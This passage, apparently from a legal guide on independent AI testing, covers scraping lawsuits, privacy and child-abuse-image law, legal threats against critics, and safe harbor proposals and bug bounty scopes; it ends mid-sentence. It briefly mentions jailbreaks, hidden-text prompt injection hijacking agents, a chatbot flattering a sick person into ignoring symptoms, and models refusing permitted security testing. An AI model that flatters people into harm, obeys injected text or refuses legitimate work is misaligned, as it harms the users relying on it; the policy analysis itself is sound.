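While researchers were asking about chatbots, companies began to use Section 1201 against scraping. Both leading cases involve SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results and sells them. Its customers include people who measure how websites rank, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Google tries to block scrapers with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and similar tests.

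Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 for getting past SearchGuard. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed the claims in July 2026. She ruled that Section 1201 doesn't protect the blocking of programs from search results that contain no copyrighted material, according to Search Engine Journal. She gave Google 21 days to rewrite its claim about copyrighted images in Knowledge Panels, the boxes of facts that appear beside some results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) explains that, to succeed, Google would have to show that the owners of the images had authorized the lock. Google amended its complaint, and SerpApi (2026) asked the judge to dismiss that version too, in a motion listed for hearing on September 29.

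Reddit has done better so far. It sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity for collecting Reddit posts from Google's results. A federal court in New York let most of the Section 1201 claims go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit could point to specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorized access, which Google's own complaint had lacked. The court rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard can't be a lock when any human can read the same posts. It compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

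The New York court ruled only on whether Reddit's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. But its reasoning is in tension with the Copyright Office's. In 2024 the Office relied partly on a case in which a website blocked some internet providers but not others, and the court held that this didn't control access. If the New York court is right, a barrier that stops only some visitors can count as an access control.

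Reading public pages while logged out carries a low risk under anti-hacking law, but a tester who counts public posts by disguising a script to get past a CAPTCHA could now face a Section 1201 claim if the pages contain other people's copyrighted writing or pictures. Copying posts by hand, or collecting them through an official API, avoids this problem. The law is less clear on scripts that question a chatbot app, because the answers may not be copyrighted and the tester may never reach the program behind them.

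The New York court also took seriously the harm to Reddit's users. Reddit lets people delete their posts, which the court thought helped them talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health, but a scraper can keep posts that their authors have deleted.

### Collecting personal data

Privacy law protects the people in a dataset whether or not the website's owner objects to the scraping. The US has no general federal privacy law, and state laws mostly regulate companies. California's applies to for-profit businesses that exceed a certain size or trade in personal data on a large scale, and it excludes most information that people have made public themselves. A hobbyist or nonprofit that counts public posts usually falls outside such laws and so doesn't need a research exemption.

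Illinois is an important exception. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers individuals as well as companies, and requires written consent before anyone collects a scan of a person's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An ordinary photograph isn't a scan, but a tester could be making a scan by running face-matching software on scraped pictures, perhaps to prove that an image generator had copied real women. The act exempts financial institutions, and federal courts have dismissed several suits against universities on that ground because they handle student loans. The exemption doesn't protect hobbyists.

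The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader. It covers public posts, has no minimum size, and can apply to an American who monitors the behavior of people in Europe. It exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's highest court decided in 2003 that this exemption doesn't cover publishing people's details on an open website, so a tester who publishes findings about identifiable people can't use it.

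Anyone covered by the GDPR needs a legal ground for collecting personal data. A hobbyist would normally rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the work has a proper purpose, that it needs the data, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose. The tester must also collect no more data than necessary, keep it safe, and usually tell people within a month that they are in the dataset.

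Information about health, politics or sex lives has extra protection. An exception covers such information when people have plainly made it public themselves, but it would be little help to someone studying Grok's images, because the women in them didn't publish the altered versions.

The GDPR relaxes some of these duties for scientific research that has safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Researchers needn't contact everyone if that would take disproportionate effort, which helps a team that has collected two million conversations. The regulation covers research broadly, including work done outside universities. But a hobbyist has no ethics board to review the plan, and would have to show in some other way that the project meets the usual standards of research.

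Journalism may be the better argument for an amateur. EU countries must make exemptions for journalistic work, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Sergejs Buivids, a Latvian man who had filmed police officers in a station and put the video on YouTube. It held that he could count as a journalist for this purpose, even though it wasn't his profession, if his only aim was to inform the public, but that not everything people post online is journalism. A hobbyist has a reasonable claim when publishing a careful report on an AI product, but a poor one when uploading the raw data with names attached. The details vary by country.

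### Testing for child abuse images

A tester's intentions matter much less under laws against sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess them. The definition includes altered pictures of real children and computer-generated images that look real, and another law covers obscene drawings. None of these offenses has an exception for research. A tester who asked an image generator for such a picture to prove that its filter failed would commit a crime if the generator produced one, and even a refused request could be evidence of an attempt.

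US law offers a narrow defense to a possession charge for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This could help a tester whose harmless request produced an illegal image, but not one who produced it on purpose.

The Constitution may protect a little more. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about private possession. It would be unwise for a tester to depend on that ruling, because the charges for producing and distributing the images stood and the government appealed.

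Researchers in the US therefore look for indirect evidence. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel used software to compare the entries with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and had a Canadian child protection organization confirm matches. Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008. The result showed what models might have learned from, but not what any of them would produce. Researchers can also test whether a product refuses lawful requests that its own rules forbid, such as requests for sexual images of adults. A failure suggests that the other filters need attention, but doesn't prove that they are broken.

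Counting images that a product has already published can still break the law, because saving a copy can be possession. A hobbyist who wanted to repeat the Grok counts would need to leave any suspected images of children to an authorized organization.

British law is similarly strict. Downloading an illegal image counts as "making" it, and having a legitimate reason is a defense to possession but not to making. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images. Testers would need official approval first, so the change would not help independent hobbyists.

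A tester who comes across such an image should record the web address and the time, keep no copy, and report it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, in the US and to the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

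## What happens when a company threatens a critic?

A company that wants a critic to stop usually starts with a lawyer's letter, and the dispute often ends there, either because the critic gives in or because the critic refuses and hears nothing more. Few of these disputes are decided in court, so most critics have to choose how to respond without knowing how a judge would rule.

### What a letter can do

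A cease-and-desist letter has no legal force of its own. No court reviews it before it is sent, and the sender chooses the deadline. In 2026 X sent one to Nitter, a volunteer project that reads public posts on X, and Nitter said it would carry on. TNW's *Nitter says it will continue despite X Corp’s cease-and-desist* pointed out that X had made a demand but had not sued or won a judgment.

A threatening letter can have legal consequences even if the critic ignores it. It can end the critic's permission to use the company's computers, which matters under anti-hacking law. If it includes proof that a statement is false and the critic repeats the statement, the company can later argue that the critic knew it was false. A critic who expects a lawsuit must also keep any relevant messages and files.

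A weak claim can silence someone because defending a lawsuit is expensive. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a company will sue and that the defense would cost $100,000. The expected cost of leaving a blog post up is

0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000,

and a hobbyist probably earns nothing from the post. In most US cases each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The tester would therefore face this cost even if the company's claim were hopeless, while the company might spend only a couple of thousand dollars on the letter.

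A dispute can be expensive even if nobody sues. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, recalled spending several months and $15,000 on lawyers' letters in a dispute that the two sides could have settled in a week.

A legal threat can keep criticism offline even after the legal claim fails. Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had linked to hacking for hire, persuaded an Indian court to order Reuters to take down its investigation, then sent demands to other publications that had covered it. According to Techdirt's *Slapp stories*, many complied. Techdirt refused, with help from EFF, and never heard from Appin again. Reuters eventually got the order overturned and restored its article, but the version on the legal site Lawfare was still redacted two years later.

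### Flock and DeFlock

Will Freeman created DeFlock.me, a website where volunteers map automated license plate readers. On January 30, 2025, a lawyer for the camera company Flock Safety demanded that he stop using the name "DeFlock" and confirm within five days that he had done so. In *"DEFLOCK"- Cease and Desist* (Matz, 2025), the lawyer argued that the name wrongly suggested that Flock had made every camera on the map. She also argued that the site's warnings about hacking gave a false impression of Flock's security.

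She based these complaints on trademark and advertising law. "Dilution" is a trademark claim against uses of a name that make a famous brand less distinctive or harm its reputation, and the owner doesn't have to show that anyone mistook one company for the other. She also alleged false advertising, although she wrote that Flock did not object to "the free dissemination of truthful information".

Flock had a small point about the map, because most of the cameras on it could have come from other makers. DeFlock had located more than 16,000 cameras by then, and EFF's *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety’s Cease and Desist Demand* (2025) puts Flock's share at "more than a third". Flock demanded that Freeman give up the name, but labeling each camera with its maker would have solved that problem.

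EFF replied on Freeman's behalf that federal dilution law exempts noncommercial uses of a trademark and criticism of its owner, and that "DeFlock" was both. The false advertising claim also looks weak, because that law covers commercial advertising and Freeman wasn't selling anything.

Freeman kept the name, and Flock doesn't seem to have sued. By June 2026 the site was tracking tens of thousands of cameras, according to *We’re Fighting Mass Surveillance Tech — and Winning* (Maass, 2026). Freeman told EFF that he had been "totally unprepared" for the letter and could see how it would bully most people. Without free lawyers, he might have had to pay for a reply or rename the project.

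### Flux and Adafruit

Adafruit, a New York company that sells electronics to hobbyists, was working on an article about Flux, which makes an AI tool for designing circuit boards. At 10:38 p.m. on May 22, 2026, the Friday before a holiday weekend, Adafruit received a letter from Jonathan Lenzner, a former FBI chief of staff and a partner at the law firm Fenwick & West. According to Adafruit (2026), Lenzner demanded that it not publish the article. He called the article's claims about Flux's intellectual property, commercial traction and user base false and potentially defamatory, and accused Adafruit of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

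Adafruit rejected both accusations. It said it had seen only information that Flux's own systems had made public through a server misconfiguration, and that it was reporting on a matter of public security as part of ordinary responsible disclosure.

The hacking claim was probably the more serious one, because the law on opening files that a company has exposed by mistake is unsettled. The defamation claim was premature, because an article that nobody has read can't have damaged a reputation. US courts almost never block a report in advance on the grounds that it might be defamatory, though a lawyer can still demand this in a letter.

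On June 1 Adafruit announced that it had paused its blog while it considered its response. The blog had published at least three posts that afternoon, including one on repairing the software in guitar amplifiers. A dispute over one article had interrupted the whole blog, though Adafruit chose to stop everything and may have wanted to draw attention to the letter.

According to a statement on Hacker News, Adafruit's founder, Limor Fried, had already written directly to Flux's founder, Matthias Wagner, to suggest discussing the dispute on a podcast of his choosing before both sides spent "lots of time and money" on lawyers. She wrote again the next day. The statement mentions no reply.

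Flux's side is hard to judge because Adafruit's announcement summarized the letter without reproducing it. A commenter who said they were an attorney found the omission suspicious and would have advised Adafruit either to publish the letter or to say nothing. Another commenter argued that publishing it would have made a settlement harder. Flux may have had good reason to worry, because a wrong report about who owns its technology or how many people use it could scare off customers and investors. It is unclear whether Adafruit's claims were accurate or how the dispute ended.

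The case shows another risk in contacting a company before publication. If Flux learned of the article that way, Adafruit's advance notice gave it time to hire a lawyer.

### What a company must prove

To win a defamation case in the US, a company must show that the critic made a false statement of fact about it to other people and was at fault in doing so. On matters of public concern, the company generally has to prove that the statement was false. The level of fault it must show depends on how prominent it is. An obscure company usually has to show only that the critic was careless, while a company that counts as a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

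The Supreme Court applied the higher standard to a product test in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). *Consumer Reports* had written in 1970 that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found this false because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine 14 years after the review was published, holding that an inaccurate description didn't prove the reviewer had lied.

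Opinions can't be defamatory unless they imply false facts. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect a critic who implies them. The safest way to express a harsh opinion is to state the true facts behind it, so readers can judge for themselves. For example, a tester could write, "This detector got 53 of these 100 samples right, so I think it's useless." It would be much riskier to write, "This company is a fraud, and people there have told me so," because readers would assume the tester had evidence of a crime.

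EFF relied on this principle when a patent attorney sued it over a blog post in its "Stupid Patent of the Month" series. It answered that its opinions rested on undisputed facts, and he dropped the case within days.

If a critic attacks only a product, the company may have to bring a different claim, called product disparagement, and would normally have to prove how much money it lost. This is difficult, so companies have a reason to argue that criticism of the product is really an attack on the business.

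### AudioEye's lawsuit against Adrian Roselli

AudioEye, like its rival accessiBe, sells an overlay for making websites accessible, and it also sells repairs done by its own staff. It had already sued accessiBe for patent infringement, false advertising and other claims, according to LFLegal's *AudioEye Sues AccessiBe for Patent Infringement* (2020). Roselli, an early critic of accessiBe, sold no such product.

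In March 2022 Roselli tweeted at one of AudioEye's clients, the research firm J.D. Power, that AudioEye "does not work". AudioEye's lawyers sent him letters on April 1 and April 13. Roselli deleted the tweets but told the lawyers he still believed they were accurate. He then published the letters on his website with links to archived copies of the tweets, which brought his criticism a new audience.

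Roselli kept criticizing AudioEye. In December he suggested that someone warn Orange County, California, which was considering a new contract with the company. On February 26, 2023, he published *#AudioEye Will Get You Sued* (Roselli, 2023), and a process server delivered the lawsuit to his house ten days later.

In its *Amended Complaint* (2023), AudioEye objected to Roselli's videos of its toolbar, which lets visitors change settings such as text size. AudioEye said he had filmed the toolbar inside a frame that few visitors would ever open, and had then implied that all of its services failed. It also objected to his claim that a legal settlement had "banned" its product at the payroll company ADP. The second objection was fair, because the passage Roselli quotes from the settlement says that products like AudioEye's "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility", which isn't a ban. AudioEye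 also says ADP later renewed its contract.

But AudioEye also sued over small observations, such as Roselli's remark that a button produced the same black outline before and after he pressed it. It asked the court to forbid him to make "defamatory or disparaging statements", which would have covered unflattering opinions as well as lies. It called his statements "libelous per se", a category in which a company doesn't have to prove its losses.

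The Orange County contract was worth $24,500 a year. Roselli guesses that AudioEye's main law firm charges well over $1,000 an hour. At that rate, 25 hours of work would have cost more than the contract paid in a year. AudioEye said it was defending its reputation with all its customers and that the damage might be impossible to repair.

Roselli's lawyers asked the court in July 2023 to dismiss the case under New York's anti-SLAPP law. In late August AudioEye's lawyers demanded all his communications about AudioEye, along with details of his income and work history. New York law pauses such demands while an anti-SLAPP motion is pending, so he didn't have to comply. Roselli couldn't tell whether AudioEye's lawyers were trying to frighten his supporters or had made a mistake.

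AudioEye dropped the lawsuit on January 3, 2024 (Roselli, 2024, *#AudioEye Has Dropped Its Suit Against Me*). In a joint statement, the two sides agreed that Roselli's remarks were opinions based only on the toolbar and that he had never been a customer. AudioEye promised at least $10,000 to the National Federation of the Blind, whose president had supported Roselli, and it can't sue him again over the same statements. Because they settled, no judge ruled on whether the lawsuit was a SLAPP.

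Roselli stopped sponsoring accessibility events when AudioEye sued him, in case he needed the money, and he wrote less. The lawsuit also worried people outside the case. A student writing a thesis on products like AudioEye's reported that one participant had called in a panic, asking not to be named. Lainey Feingold, a disability rights lawyer whom AudioEye had also accused of making false statements, wrote in LFLegal's *Case is Over! New Low in the Accessibility "Industry"* (2023) that she had felt the effect too. She and Roselli are friends, so her account isn't neutral, but fear is a reasonable response to a lawsuit that names several other critics.

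Roselli thinks his reputation brought him help that lesser-known critics don't get. He names Julie Moynat, a French consultant whom another accessibility company, FACIL'iti, had been suing since 2021.

### Anti-SLAPP laws and their gaps

Anti-SLAPP laws let a critic ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit early. The details vary by state, but the company typically has to show that its claim has merit before the critic has spent much on the case. A critic who wins can often recover lawyers' fees from the company, so a lawyer may take the case without upfront payment.

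New York strengthened its anti-SLAPP law in 2020, and it now covers public statements on almost any matter of public interest. A company that sues over such a statement must prove actual malice even if it isn't a public figure. AudioEye would have had to show that Roselli knew his statements were false or seriously doubted they were true, which would have been hard after he had told its lawyers that he believed them.

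There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, and in 2025 about a dozen states, including Alabama and Wisconsin, had none. State anti-SLAPP laws also don't apply to federal claims. In X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Judge Breyer used California's law to strike the contract claim but had to decide the hacking claim under the ordinary rules. California's law also excludes many statements a company makes about a competitor's product to promote its own, so a rival that publishes a damaging test may get no protection.

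Some federal appeals courts, including the one for New York, have refused to apply the special procedures in state anti-SLAPP laws. Flux could have used an anti-hacking claim, which is federal, to get into federal court, where Adafruit might have lost some of the protection that Roselli had.

Anti-SLAPP protection has also weakened in federal courts in the western states. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court can't appeal immediately, reversing a position it had held for 22 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Road House’ Writer Abandons Appeal to Toss MGM Counterclaim* (2025). A tester who loses the motion there may have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court can review the decision.

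### How English law differs

English law is harder on critics in that they have to prove their statements are substantially true, so a tester who is right but can't prove it may lose the case.

Since the Defamation Act 2013 took effect, a company suing a critic has had to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The act protects honest opinions if the critic indicates what they are based on. It also protects statements on matters of public interest if the critic reasonably believed that publishing them was in the public interest. A tester who published careful methods and asked the company for comment would have a good chance of succeeding with the public interest defense.

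The loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, which deters weak claims but makes defending a doubtful case riskier. A 2023 law provides for the early dismissal of SLAPPs, but only those about economic crime. It might protect a critic who accuses an AI company of fraud but not one who says that its chatbot gives bad advice.

English courts will hear a defamation claim against someone who lives outside the UK only if England is clearly the most appropriate place to bring it. Even if a company won there, a US court would generally refuse to enforce the judgment against an American critic unless English law had protected speech at least as much as US law does, or the critic would have lost in the US too.

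### Subpoenas

A subpoena is more serious than a cease-and-desist letter because it is a legal order to hand over evidence or testify, and a court can punish people who ignore it. But in US federal cases, a lawyer can issue one without asking a judge first and can send it to people who aren't part of the lawsuit.

OpenAI used subpoenas in 2025 while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission. Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Calvin said the subpoena asked for his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had worked on and lawmakers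 were still debating. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said Encode's support for Musk, and funding it had not "fully disclosed", raised fair questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. The funding question seems reasonable, since Encode had chosen to take part in the case. The connection between messages about a state bill and Musk's claims is less clear.

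Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

Encode told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund it and that it would hand over nothing. By October 10, Encode had heard nothing more. People who receive a federal subpoena can usually object in writing within 14 days, and the other side must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. But recipients need to know they can object, and probably need a lawyer to do it well.

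Encode and the Midas Project campaign on policy rather than testing products, but a company could subpoena a tester too. This would most endanger the tester's sources, such as an employee who had explained how a benchmark worked. Many states have laws that protect journalists' sources, but whether they cover a hobbyist with a blog depends on the state.

### When the company is right

A company may send a legal threat because it has suffered real harm, as MeetingTV says it did from Koi Security's mistaken report.

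AudioEye's complaint describes a more defensible letter than the ones it sent to Roselli. In December 2021 the website Tech Times published an article about AudioEye under the name David Thompson. AudioEye said that the article was false and that it couldn't verify that Thompson worked with the site. Its lawyers asked Tech Times for a retraction or clarification, and the site removed the article immediately. AudioEye suspected that a competitor was behind the article but offered no proof in the complaint. Roselli later cited the article, presumably believing it was accurate.

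A company with a fair complaint can identify the false sentence, supply evidence and ask for a correction. Upstage got an apology by showing its evidence in public, but other companies may be unable to do that because their evidence contains trade secrets or customers' data.

Stronger protection for critics also makes it harder for the victims of bad reports to win. In MeetingTV's case, a start-up is suing a security firm that now belongs to a much larger company, unlike the usual picture of a SLAPP, in which a rich company sues a poor critic. Under New York's standard, a start-up in that position would have to prove that the security firm knew its report was false or had serious doubts about it. Proving only that nobody had checked the report properly wouldn't be enough.

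## What would a legal safe harbor for AI testers say, and how much of one exists?

Anti-SLAPP laws help a critic only after a company has sued. A safe harbor can work earlier, because the company states in advance which tests it permits and promises not to sue people who run them. Software companies have made such promises for years to people who look for security flaws. AI companies make them too, but the promises rarely extend to people who check how a chatbot behaves or whether its advertised score is true.

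### The model from computer security

The safe harbor at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, is worded typically. GitHub treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains Section 1201. It promises not to take civil or criminal action, or to alert the police, over accidental or good-faith violations. It also grants a limited exemption from its site policies when the research would break them.

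The word "authorized" matters most, because a company that has authorized the access in writing has undermined any hacking claim it might bring. The exemption from site policies similarly undermines a breach of contract claim.

A company can't promise testers immunity from prosecution, though its written permission would make a hacking charge hard to prove. Permission wouldn't protect a tester who generated an illegal image, because no company can authorize that.

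Companies also limit what they authorize. IBM excludes tests that overload a system, physical break-ins, phishing, and any testing that takes data out.

HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other organizations, offers standard wording called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. The standard wording saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for every company, and new programs include it by default. HackerOne lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service among the organizations that give researchers a safe harbor.

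The Gold Standard covers people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A parent who discovers that a homework chatbot gives children advice about drugs probably hasn't found one. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research has the same gap. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne has asked the department for guidance.

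### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies extend the safe harbor model from security research to testing for any behavior their usage policies forbid, such as producing hate speech. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter, according to Stanford HAI.

In July 2023, many AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report faults, but more than a year later Stanford HAI called their progress uneven. By the time of the proposal, The New York Times had also sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI had argued that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. A company might use hacking law against a tester in the same way.

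Under the legal half of the proposal, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. The company would give up claims under Section 1201, treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, and waive any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

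The technical half protects the tester's account, since a company that has promised not to sue can still lock a researcher out. Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest research that had led to suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They asked companies to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith testers, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone they had penalized wrongly. Companies would also promise not to use possible harm to their interests as a reason to limit research.

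In return, testers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If a flaw exposed that data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

Companies would still need to tell researchers from abusers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, nonprofits or government bodies could vouch for people in advance. Each organization would have its own API keys, so the company could trace misuse to the organization that had vouched for the user. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual and hear appeals afterwards, ideally with independent reviewers.

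Hobbyists would do better with appeals, because a university has little reason to vouch for a stranger like Fynn. Longpre and colleagues also concede that companies might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics.

The proposal would protect tests of safety claims better than tests of other claims. It covers "investigation into behavior of the AI system", which on a plain reading includes running a benchmark. But its definition of good faith, adapted from the Justice Department's, requires testers to use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Someone who reruns a coding test to show that a company inflated its score may not qualify, because they are mostly protecting customers' money.

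### Newer wording

In 2025 Longpre and Appel summarized a paper by 34 authors that includes legal language for companies to adopt. They recommend that a company take no legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. This would help testers, because a company that suspected bad faith would need evidence before taking legal action. They also want companies to accept anonymous reports and to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

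HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, published in January 2026, protects good-faith testing for a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The addition of "unintended outcome" is important because a chatbot that flatters a sick person into ignoring a symptom may have no flaw or vulnerability in its software. A company that adopts the statement agrees to exempt the research from terms that would interfere with it, not to sue or report the researcher, and to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues.

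The statement may exclude some conduct, such as withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, or copying a system to build a competitor. It also protects only research that the tester has reported to the company while the program is active, so a journalist who publishes without filing a report would not qualify.

The statement doesn't mention account bans. The exemption from the terms removes the usual reason for a ban, but a company can still ban testers if its contract lets it suspend anyone at any time. HackerOne explains that adopting the statement doesn't change a company's list of products open to testing, so a company could display the safe harbor badge while leaving its main chatbot off the list.

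It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's framework. HackerOne (2026) offered it to customers but named no adopters in the announcement, though it listed Anthropic among the organizations that use its platform. In a record of Anthropic's bug bounty program from May 7, 2026, the fields for both of HackerOne's safe harbors are blank. The record for an older Anthropic program, which had closed and sent researchers to the new one, marks the Gold Standard as adopted. The blank fields don't prove that Anthropic refused either safe harbor, but its new program does have its own, narrower promise.

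Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month as HackerOne's announcement, considered professional auditors as well as volunteers. They feared that a company might sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price, and that auditors would then avoid the riskiest systems. They recommended safe harbors from both lawmakers and companies, with protection against account suspensions as well as lawsuits. To qualify, a tester would have to follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and break no other laws. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met these conditions.

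They also warned against a "liability gap". Suppose an auditor wrongly certifies a medical chatbot as safe and it injures someone. If the law shields the auditor because the audit was in good faith, and the company because it passed the audit, the injured person may have nobody to sue. This is much less of a problem with uninvited testers, who usually publish faults instead of certificates. But a mistaken accusation can also do damage, as MeetingTV says Koi's report did, so a safe harbor for testing shouldn't automatically cover every statement the tester makes about the results.

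### What companies promise now

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its bug bounty policy, if it decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. It presumes good faith when people follow its rules, but the program excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Anthropic invites people to email it about safety problems and jailbreaks, but its legal promise applies to research done under the policy, so people who send those emails can't be sure that it protects them.

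The rules on publication are also restrictive. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose the vulnerabilities they discover, but it asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from the company, and it sets no deadline for giving it. The 2024 proposal's usual 90-day deadline would prevent a company from delaying an embarrassing report indefinitely. Anthropic's policy is better for researchers in one respect, because if the company changes it, the old version still governs vulnerabilities that people have already disclosed.

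OpenAI made the clearest concession to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to the proposers' post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The proposers considered the scope ambiguous, and the word "academic" is a problem for hobbyists. They also noted that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, permitted "intentional stress testing" of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

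OpenAI's current pages are hard to piece together. Its disclosure page welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to its bug bounty rules, but makes no promise about lawsuits. A separate policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around OpenAI's content rules, and directs people to other channels for those.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that aren't conventional security flaws. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm.

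Google made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it launched a bounty for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) were out of scope, though Google encouraged people to report them anyway. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI assistant, and its terms include a "Legal Safe Harbor".

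A company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty won't necessarily sue someone over one, because a bounty's scope mainly determines what the company will pay for. But testers who want certainty need an explicit promise, and companies make those promises most clearly for the research they reward.

Little of this covers testing for false claims. The programs cover security and safety faults, so a tester who finds that a model scores 70% on a test where its maker advertised 90% has nothing to submit. Yet testers often need permission to run such a test if it requires a script or the contract has an anti-benchmarking clause.

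### What lawmakers have required

Lawmakers have done more for evaluators whom companies choose than for those who test products without being invited. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a provision of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that requires companies that sign the code to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. Both rules create work for professionals, but neither stops a company from closing a volunteer tester's account.

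In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, experts who advised California's governor, endorsed safe harbors for third-party evaluators as a way to make AI companies more transparent. California later enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined that law and nine other state measures in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four of the ten, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, are now law. None creates an offense for researchers or offers them a safe harbor.

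That review is about people who use AI models to test other systems, not people who test the models themselves, though the groups overlap because a tester may use one company's coding agent to examine another company's app. The laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks, so Disclose.io fears that developers will refuse more requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission to test a system. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing such requests before the laws were drafted.

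Michigan's bill has the broadest wording, covering any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". California's law and several others cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes attacks in which a person directs each step, but it may include an automated scanner running with the owner's permission. These laws set thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an ordinary test would fall far below them.

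Connecticut's law has the most useful definition of a cyberattack for testers. It covers access that is "without authorization", or beyond what the owner granted, and that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test therefore isn't a cyberattack, and a company that published a safe harbor would presumably be authorizing tests of its own systems. Even without permission, a person who only watched an open camera's video would probably fall outside the definition, because watching doesn't impair the data or the system.

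But the definition only determines which risks a developer must plan for. It doesn't prohibit the developer from treating a legitimate test as misuse or change the hacking laws that apply to the tester.

### A sample clause and four tests

A clause that drew on these proposals and also covered false claims might read:

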